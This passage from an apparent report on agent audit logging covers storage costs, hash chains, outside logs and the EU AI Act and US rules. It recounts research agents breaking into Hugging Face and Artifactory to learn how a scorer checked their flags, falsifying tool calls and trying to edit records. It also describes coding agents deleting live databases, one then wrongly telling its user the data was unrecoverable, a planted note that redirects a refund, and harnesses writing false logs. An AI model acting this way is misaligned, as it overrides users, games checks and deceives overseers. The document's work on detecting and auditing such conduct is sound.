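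| The first transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity | OpenAI selected them by signs of the break-in, and a complete set needed much more time | Partly, documented, and largely fixed in mid-August |
| Short stretches missing from most transcripts | Partly resets of the sandboxes | No, a side effect of the design |
| Some transcripts end too early | Unknown | Unknown |
| Messages sent through other channels | The data came from one part of Artifactory | No such reason given |
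| Almost a quarter of the files on the board are incomplete or corrupted | Mostly unknown, though some agents seem to have stopped partway through sending a file | Unknown |
| Board messages from before 6 July | OpenAI replaced the compromised Artifactory | No, containment |
| No new experiments on the main model | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident | No, containment |
| Details missing from the published report | OpenAI redacted them as intellectual property | No, confidentiality |

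The missing times are the clearest case of a gap that resource limits explain. Each transcript came with an approximate start and end, but nothing in between. The researchers worked around this by looking for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it ran a command that prints the date. They then assumed that the entries between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time t₁ at entry a and t₂ at entry b, the estimate for an entry i between them is

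t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁)(i − a)/(b − a).

Suppose an agent saw a clock time of 14:00 at log entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260. Linear interpolation puts entry 220 at 14:10. But if the agent spent the first 25 minutes waiting for one slow command, the true time was closer to 14:27.

The method worked well. Wijk and colleagues hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones therefore had close neighbours. In a few cases, the researchers could not be certain which of several agents had made a discovery first.

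OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so the researchers could check their estimates. Exact times therefore existed for at least some actions, and the difficulty seems to have been retrieving them and matching them to the transcripts. Writing the time next to each transcript entry would have avoided that difficulty. A timestamp takes about 20 characters, so 200 of them would add about 4 KB to the 840 KB transcript of the 100-turn run in the cost example.

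A sandbox reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from the transcript, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent's erased period. That agent later noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it had written but did not remember sending. With an append-only log, the harness could have recorded the reset and kept the earlier entries.

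Agents also falsified some tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues judge these to be small and obvious tests. However, OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

The message board was also imperfect evidence. Agents had again gained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July, so they could have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied the board the next day. The researchers found failed attempts to do so but no successful ones, and they think significant changes are unlikely. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through Artifactory. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets.

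Accounts differ on what happened to the older messages. Willison, drawing on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, lists their deletion among the steps OpenAI took after the outage. OpenAI writes that it took the old Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. Both can be true if the new Artifactory started empty while a copy of the old one survived. Either way, the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the change.

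### What the records settled and what they left open

The records were good enough to establish the main facts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most or all of these ran on two models, and about 95 per cent ran on one of the two, an unreleased research model. The researchers could trace the attack from the first stolen credentials to the point where hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. The loss of 10 per cent of the board's activity is unlikely to change any of these findings.

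Hugging Face had inferred from its own records that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found from the chains of thought that this was not the main motive. Many agents had already worked out how to calculate their flags, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have submitted their flags without the break-in.

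Hugging Face could hardly have learned the agents' reasons from its server logs, because an agent that downloads a test dataset leaves the same entry whatever it hopes to find there. OpenAI had the transcripts, but it still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The agents had various reasons, and some of them probably fit that description, but two teams investigating the same runs can evidently emphasize different reasons.

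The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and continued anyway. A search for agents that tried to warn a person found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to recognise such cases, so it may have missed some, but a warning would probably have left some trace outside the transcripts, and nobody has reported one.

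The accounts differ on some details. noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, dates the first commands in the Modal customer's sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first code execution there at 08:30. OpenAI also writes that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The parties may have counted different things or had different parts of the record. None of the accounts explains the differences, which hardly change the overall story but could be very important in a lawsuit.

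The researchers could not answer other questions because evidence was missing. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspect that something external ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. They also could not say how the agents would have tried to cheat in their final submissions, partly because some transcripts lack their endings.

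A third group of questions was out of scope. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's report covers some of this, but no outsider has confirmed its account, and more detailed logs would not have changed that.

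### When coding agents delete databases

Few companies could give investigators a thousand transcripts and $400,000 in model credits. In ordinary deployments, the agent's user often has to work out what happened from a chat window and the state of the damaged system.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which offers programming tools online. He wrote in public posts that the agent had deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

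The two men's posts show what happened but not why. When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had panicked. That answer is weak evidence, because the model wrote it after the event and in response to a question that assumed a mistake. The agent had also told him that he could not restore the data, but he succeeded when he tried. The posts include screenshots of the conversation but no complete transcript of the run. Neither man attributed the lack of a complete transcript to cost or storage, and Replit may well have had fuller records that it did not publish.

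Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, could explain much more about a similar accident in early 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a written description. Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file, which lists everything it manages, on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to create duplicates. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it the old state file. The agent ran a command that deleted everything listed in the file, including the live database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too, but Amazon restored the data from a snapshot about a day later.

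Grigorev had followed the session in his terminal, so he could quote from it in his published account. Before running the command, the agent wrote that Terraform had created the systems and that removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. This is far better evidence than Replit's agent provided, because the agent wrote it before the deletion, when nobody had asked it to justify a mistake. The message suggests that the agent chose the command for convenience and did not realise that the list included the live platform. Grigorev's account leaves no major gap in the sequence of events.

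Grigorev had far more evidence than Kubo's team or Anthropic. Kubo's team had an audit log without the content of its agent's requests, and Anthropic had no monitoring record of the agent that deleted jobs on its cluster.

Logging can also fail while the rest of a system works normally. Portkey runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models and logs them. *Resolved*, a Portkey notice to customers, explains that a software update made some writes to the log database fail between 15 and 17 January. The gateway kept handling requests, so customers had no reason to suspect a problem until they looked for their logs. Portkey recovered more than 650,000 entries from a queue of failed writes, but some entries from a period of about 29 hours may be permanently lost because the queue kept them only for a limited time.

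A programming error caused this loss, and a storage limit made part of it permanent. Portkey does not say why it chose that limit. The notice does not concern a particular agent incident, but it is useful to anyone investigating one from those 29 hours. Without the notice, an investigator who found no entry for a tool call might conclude that the agent never made the call.

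## Keeping complete records at lower cost

An operator can make an agent's log much smaller without losing any content, because most of a typical log is repetition. If the harness saves the whole message list at every turn, the log of the 100-turn run from the cost example takes 44.4 MB, and object storage for a million such logs costs $7,992 a year. The steps below cut that cost to $28 a year, and the first step accounts for nearly all of the saving.

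### Writing each message once

Each model call normally starts with the same text as the call before it. The harness can compare the two and log only the new text. This reduces the run's log to 0.84 MB and the yearly bill for a million runs to $151.

The comparison also shows when the harness has changed earlier text. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that when a harness shortens an old tool result, the input stops matching the provider's cache from that point on, so the provider bills again for the shortened result and every turn after it. The log only has to record the shortened result and, as with summaries, a note of what it replaced.

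*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data eight agent frameworks leave on disk. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph, which saved the full history at every step, left 323 MB on average. LlamaIndex left 56 MB of snapshots, but the newest one took up only 645 KB. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now stores repeated messages only once in the logs of Inspect, its software for testing agents, and compresses the result. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, this makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller and shrinks the logs of longer runs even more.

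### Storing repeated items once, then compressing them

Some text also repeats between runs. Every run of the refund agent uses the same system prompt, and many runs fetch the same returns policy. The harness can compute a hash of each large item, store the item once under that hash, and write only the hash in the log. In the 100-turn run, the system prompt accounts for 40 KB. If a third of the tool results are also already stored, the run's log shrinks to about 0.60 MB.

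Yu and colleagues tested such a store on 70 runs of the seven frameworks that kept any data. It moved every text longer than 1 KB into compressed storage under its hash, which made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. All 310 files passed the checks after restoration, and the conversation history was as easy to reconstruct as before. Most operators would probably see smaller reductions, because the frameworks had saved many copies and the tasks included instructions to reread files.

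Sharing items between runs complicates deletion. If two customers' runs refer to the same stored text, the shop can delete it only when neither run needs it. Anyone who can query the store could also test whether it contains a particular short text, such as a bank account number. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping a separate store for each customer organisation, and mixing a secret value into the hash where even a match between two texts is sensitive.

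Compression then brings the run to 0.20 MB, assuming a ratio of three to one, which is cautious for text that no longer contains large repeats. An operator that can't change its harness could instead compress each finished run as a whole. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this would have reduced LangGraph's 5.10 MB per task to about 0.04 MB, less than the 0.50 MB in the hash store. But a reader would have to decompress the entire archive to look at one message.

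### Cheap archives and a small index

Investigators rarely need an old log within seconds, so older logs can move to slower, cheaper storage. tianpan.co suggests keeping the last one to three days on fast disks, the next 30 to 90 days on cheaper ones, and everything older in object storage, where a byte costs roughly a hundredth as much as on the fast disks. Object storage usually also charges for each write, so packing the log of a finished run into one file is cheaper than uploading it as a hundred small ones.

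An archive is useful only if somebody can find the right run. Monitoring tools typically index traces by time and trace ID, but a customer who complains about a refund knows neither. tianpan.co recommends also indexing the customer, transaction and ticket numbers. An index entry might contain the time, customer, tool, amount, destination account and location of the full record. If the shop writes a 200-byte entry for each of the 100 tool calls, the index adds 20 KB per run. On day 45, the shop could look up the customer, fetch one file and read the planted note. It could then search for the account ending in 9031 and find any other refunds sent there.

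| Step | Size of the 100-turn run | Cost of a million runs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message list saved every turn | 44.4 MB | $7,992 |
| New text only | 0.84 MB | $151 |
| Repeated items stored once | 0.60 MB | $108 |
| Compression | 0.20 MB | $36 |
| Archive storage after 90 days | 0.20 MB | $11 |
| Index added in CloudWatch | 0.22 MB | $28 |

The table uses the earlier list prices and leaves out fees for writing and retrieving files. An operator with little engineering time could reasonably stop after the second row. The later steps matter more for an operator who would otherwise keep everything searchable, since 840 GB of new text would cost $722 in CloudWatch over the same year.

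An index limits what anyone can look up quickly, but the shop can add another index later. If it had not indexed destination accounts, it could scan the archive and build that index after the complaint, whereas if it had kept only a sample, it could not recover the records it had discarded.

### What can vary with risk

An operator can safely make some logs slower to search than others and keep them for less time. The refund agent's records might be searchable within seconds for 90 days and kept for two years, while the records of an agent that suggests product titles might go straight to an archive and be deleted after a month. A slow search only delays an investigation. Keeping records for less time is riskier, but the operator still knows which dates the log covers.

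Coverage of consequential actions can't vary in the same way and has to be complete. An action is consequential if it changes something outside the harness or discloses information, as a payment or an email does. If the shop logs every payment, a missing entry is evidence that the agent did not pay. If it logs only 99 per cent of them, a missing entry could also mean that the software skipped a payment.

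The record also has to include what led to the action. A run may look harmless until its last step, so the harness has to keep the earlier text at least until the run ends. It can treat the run as low-risk and sample it at a lower rate only after that.

The same distinction helps with delay. The harness could wait for a durable write before each payment and refuse to pay if the write fails, while buffering its records of searches and other reads. If the log service went down, the agent would then be unable to issue refunds but could still answer questions about deliveries.

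A log can delete the content of an old entry and still keep the record of the action. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine. The system erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries. Each entry includes a hash of its content, so an auditor can still check the sequence after the content is erased.

### Hash chains and outside anchors

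A complete archive is weak evidence if somebody can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain exposes many such edits by including in each entry the hash of the one before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the first entry uses the fixed word GENESIS in place of a previous hash. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts, the hash of entry i is

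hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁).

The refund run might produce these three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. Real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched the order, with the account ending in 2207 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Fetched the customer notes, including the planted instruction | 7c1e | b40d |
| 3 | Paid $180 to the account ending in 9031 | b40d | 25fa |

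If an employee removes the planted instruction from entry 2, the entry's hash changes to, say, e813. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b40d, so a program that checks the chain reports a break.

The chain has two weaknesses. Nothing comes after entry 3, so the employee could change its account number and recalculate its hash without causing a mismatch. An employee with full access could also change entry 2 and recalculate every hash from there on. The forged chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash, perhaps 91d7.

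An outside anchor addresses both. The shop sends the latest hash, 25fa, to somebody it doesn't control, and an auditor later compares that copy with the end of the chain. The anchor reveals nothing about the customer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to put an anchor, including trusted timestamping services, public transparency logs and shared ledgers. It points out that if the operator runs the append-only log itself, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

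In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these methods by tampering with a log of 10,000 events. Their system is unrelated to the blog post with almost the same name. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing them only at the last event. The researchers then grouped every 100 events into a Merkle tree, which hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With the committed trees, the system caught the changes at all ten positions. An operator can also use a tree to prove that one event belongs to the group by disclosing about seven hashes instead of the other 99 events. But only anchoring exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows different ones to different people.

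### What hashing adds to the bill

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, using synthetic logs of up to 10,000 tool calls, and ran each test 30 times. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, compared with 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes for the full system. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system had to prepare and sign an anchor. The 30 milliseconds don't include sending the anchor, which the researchers expect a real deployment to do in the background.

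The 100-turn run takes almost 16 minutes. With one event per turn, the full system would add about 24 KB of storage and a few hundredths of a second. A durable write of 10 milliseconds takes about 200 times as long as the median event. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a time on a similar scale, at 22.42 microseconds per event with a hash chain and 0.24 without one, for 10,000 events on a single processor core. The chain is 93 times slower than adding items to a list in memory, but both are too fast for anyone waiting on a model to notice.

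Anchoring can cost more than storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their anchors on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events, with one anchor per 100 events, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A million 100-turn runs produce 100 million events, so anchoring them would cost about $2,300 even on the cheaper network, or $230 with one anchor per 1,000 events.

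Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that prevents changes to existing data is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both parties trust it. A blockchain is more useful when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral party beforehand.

An intruder who takes over the machine could rewrite the entries logged since the last anchor. At one event per second and 100 events per anchor, that is up to 100 seconds of history. Anchoring also cannot guarantee that entries written after the break-in are true.

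### Integrity does not prove completeness

A log can be incomplete even when its hash chain is intact. Zhao and colleagues prove this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records.

Suppose the shop claims that its agent has paid refunds only to accounts on file. In one history, the agent pays one refund to an account on file, and the harness logs it. In the other, the agent also pays a second refund to a thief, and the harness does not log it. The log and its hashes, signatures and anchors are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only this log has to reach the same verdict in both. Since the claim is true in the first history but false in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

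The proof assumes that the shop may leave out actions but never invents any, and that outside parties accurately record what passes through them. It applies to any integrity check on the entries the shop supplies, because a hash can protect an entry only once it exists. One authentic record of a payment to the wrong account is enough to disprove the claim, but to confirm it, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any such payment.

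In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed and hash-chained log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The fourth email may have bypassed the agent's logging, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Comparing the two records doesn't show which of these happened, but it reveals a discrepancy that the log alone would not.

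### A log outside the harness

Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment that shows the same limit in practice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 logs, because it protected whatever the harness wrote.

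The researchers had also recorded the runs from outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model saved every request and reply, and other software recorded which programs ran and which files changed. Checking this log and the harness's own log against each other exposed all 28 falsehoods.

That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed their rules in advance and applied them to 84 new runs from three harnesses. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading was much less effective. In a separate test with 115 altered logs, the best AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

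The outside log also revealed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and similar reasons, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from its logs, and 19 of 28 runs had at least one gap. The harness had refused most of the missing calls, so these never ran. The gaps came from how the harness handles replies, and there is no sign that cost, delay or storage contributed. UK AISI has likewise had to fix Inspect to stop agent commands from bypassing its transcript recording.

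Dai and colleagues found that none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Adding such a record causes little delay. Their proxy added a median of 1.2 milliseconds per model call, or about an eighth of a second over 100 calls. The outside log needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. It actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the recorder saved each version.

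An outside log can also be incomplete or false. The last tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy doesn't record it. A harness could also give the model the same false result that it writes in its own log. When the researchers tried this, the proxy recorded the false result, but in all 11 runs where it occurred, the record of programs showed that the tests had failed. An operator that controls both logs can falsify both, but they can be checked against the model provider's copies of the calls. Those copies matched the outside log on all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, but for two other harnesses the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

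An operator can start with records that other companies already keep. The shop could compare its payment log with the payment company's list every night. A day's list of 10,000 refunds, at 100 bytes each, takes up 1 MB. The comparison would expose a payment that the harness never logged, but it would not have flagged the $180 refund, because both records show the account ending in 9031.

### What remains costly

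Engineering makes a complete log cheap to store, but reading it still takes a long time. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 test runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. If the average were 10,000 words, one person reading at the pace assumed earlier would need about two years of full-time work. An index removes most of this reading when somebody reports a specific refund. It helps much less when nobody knows what went wrong, although a cheap first filter can narrow the search, as it did for Anthropic's 481 million transcripts.

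Protecting a log's contents also takes continuing work. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's intermediate messages may contain sensitive data that nobody meant to show the user. A complete log preserves those messages, and an outside log adds a second copy that needs the same protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator could let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. But the system derives the keys for each group of events from a shared key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole group. Destroying only an event's own key also doesn't erase the event, because the system can derive that key again. Somebody therefore has to manage the keys, approve access and handle deletion requests for as long as the log exists.

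Records are hardest to join when they belong to different organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives a request may all be separate parties. In the refund case, the shop has the transcript, the model provider may have copies of the calls, and the payment company knows where the money went. A shared transaction number would take up a few dozen bytes in each log, but all three companies would have to record it and keep their logs long enough. If one of them lost its log, an anchor would prove only that the log had existed.

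## Minimum logging rules and proposed standards

No common rule requires the shop, its model provider and the payment company to keep matching records. The EU comes closest to creating one. Its AI Act requires logs from some AI systems, but that requirement does not apply yet and will not cover most agents. US lawmakers have mostly asked AI developers to report incidents. The detailed advice on what to log comes from researchers and standards bodies.

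### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act imposes logging duties only for high-risk systems. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

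The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls, arguments or reasoning.

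Articles 19 and 26 govern how long logs are kept. Providers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls, and other laws, in particular data protection law, can override them. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

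The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than its minimum for technical documentation. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Articles 18 and 21 as requiring providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years and to give the authorities access to its logs on request. An official investigating a system in its third year could therefore count on finding the documentation, but not the logs from its first two years.

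Article 12 requires the system to be capable of logging, so it is not entirely clear whether a deployer that switches logging off breaks it. The deployer would probably break Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, but only if those instructions say to leave logging on.

The limit to logs "under their control" matters for agents because their records are often split among several companies. The provider of a recruitment agent may run the harness while another company runs the model and holds the raw reasoning. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the model's supplier will give. The agreement could cover model versions and reasoning text, but the Act mentions neither.

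Researchers disagree about how much Article 12 of the EU AI Act demands. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but objects under Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. A log can't show that such oversight was possible if it lacks the information needed to answer the question the overseer had to decide.

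The second reading fits the text better, because Article 12 lists the purposes of logging and leaves the contents of the logs open. Under either reading, a provider would be wise to record what a person saw when they approved an action.

### The new dates

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

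- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The preamble does not mention the cost of storing logs.

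Systems put on the market before the relevant date are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. But developers rarely go long without changing an agent, and a new model might well count as a significant change.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to retain all the data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The office supervises most systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, which would include coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Like the court order on ChatGPT logs, such an order can protect only records that still exist.

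### Agents outside the Act's logging rules

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III.

Customer service is not one of the eight high-risk areas, so the refund agent would have no logging duty, even though it can send money to a thief. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that transparency duties still apply to such agents. The shop would have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, but it could delete the conversation afterwards.

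If the shop also used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would normally be high-risk, even if a manager approved every decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The provider could still claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk of harm, but it would have to document its reasons and register the system.

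An agent run at home may have no one responsible for its log. *Right to History* (2026), which presents a recorder for such agents, argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, but that the owner of a personal agent is provider, deployer and overseer at once. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system's release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Even if the Act's logging articles had been in force, they would therefore probably not have applied to the tests behind the OpenAI and Claude break-ins. None of the agent incidents described so far clearly involved a high-risk system.

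### The EU's code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers companies that develop general-purpose models, regardless of what agents other people build with them. A voluntary code of practice explains how these companies can comply. Its rules on incidents apply to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

Ezell and colleagues quote the code's third draft, which required signatories to report the chain of events in a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable" and to analyse the root cause. The final version, from July 2025, keeps both requirements, and the analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them. Signatories must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and keep what they gather about the incident for at least five years.

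These duties begin when a developer learns of an incident, and the code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary transcripts before then. If a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days and discovers an incident after 72, as in the case of the false police tip, it can truthfully report that it can't reconstruct the chain of events, and it would then have to keep that report for five years.

### US laws and bills

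Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires AI developers to log what their agents do. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer that redacts a document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. An earlier version of the New York bill would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but it didn't cover the runs of deployed agents.

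Three major federal proposals were pending in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These central measures concern model releases, not agent logs.

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would presumably want to read logs, but a right to read logs doesn't require anyone to create them. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could encourage or discourage logging, because a full log might clear a developer or prove its fault.

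### What Ezell and colleagues would have operators keep

The most detailed proposal, by Ezell and fellow researchers, separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should hold back and give investigators on request.

| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times, locations, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component |
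| The system | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and settings such as the temperature and random seed | Training methods and data, evaluation results, safety measures, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and instructions, its access requirements, and what it collects about users | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, what instructions it had, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

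Logging the items on the list would have filled several gaps in real cases. Kubo's audit log recorded which service account made a change but not what changed, which a record of the tool's state before and after would have shown. In the refund case, a record of the model's inputs would have included the whole planted note.

For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want developers to arrange secure access to the version of the harness code or model that was running at the time. Investigators could then replay the run.

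The proposal is less specific about how long to keep logs. It recommends a default period, which the operator extends if an investigation is needed, and cites Anthropic's 2025 practice as a model: 30 days normally, and up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Thirty days would be too short for the refund case, but Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents that can do more harm, such as those with access to purchasing accounts, and these would surely include an agent that pays refunds.

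According to the paper, many developers keep logs only briefly because of storage costs and privacy policies. Few other sources cite storage as a general cause of missing agent records, but the paper gives no figures on how often storage is the real reason.

### Standards in preparation

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of leading AI developers and government institutes. It recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, which is more than any of the laws require. The document isn't binding, however, and most deployers couldn't follow this advice on their own because their model provider withholds the raw reasoning.

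NIST has approached agents' logs mainly through identity. In February 2026, it published a concept paper on how to identify software agents and authorise their actions. To inform a future project, NIST asked the public how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation, but it set no requirements. A more recent NIST draft on documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to future work, according to Zhao. The draft would therefore not cover a harness, its tools or its approval steps, which are all parts of a system.

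The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has gone into more detail. Its draft on agent authorisation, as Zhao describes it, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. A minimum record of the refund would therefore show that the agent had asked to make a payment, but would omit the account ending in 9031. In its guidance, OWASP, a software security non-profit, does ask operators to log such arguments.

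The draft is stricter about approval. It does not count a click in the agent's own chat window as authorisation unless the server that issues permissions has a matching record.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. In 2025 it reached the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. In September 2026, Zhao still described standards bodies as drafting guidance on logging.

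Standards bodies in Europe intend to use the standard to support Article 12. If the EU formally recognises a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. This standard may therefore supply the list of fields that Article 12 lacks. A weak list would be hard to improve later, because companies would have built their logs around it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the paper with the GENESIS hash chain, describes a trail that covers more than a single run and connects technical events, such as evaluations and deployments, to approvals, waivers and other human decisions. In the refund case, it could show who had allowed the agent to pay up to $200 without restricting where the money went. It would be less useful for finding the planted note.

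### How the rules compare

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Reasoning or internals | Retention | Sampling | Who holds the record and who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with a list of fields only for remote biometrics | Not mentioned | At least six months | Not mentioned | Provider or deployer; authorities on request |
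| EU code | Serious incidents, with the inputs and outputs behind them | Not mentioned | Five years, for information about an incident | Not mentioned | Model developer; the AI Office receives the report |
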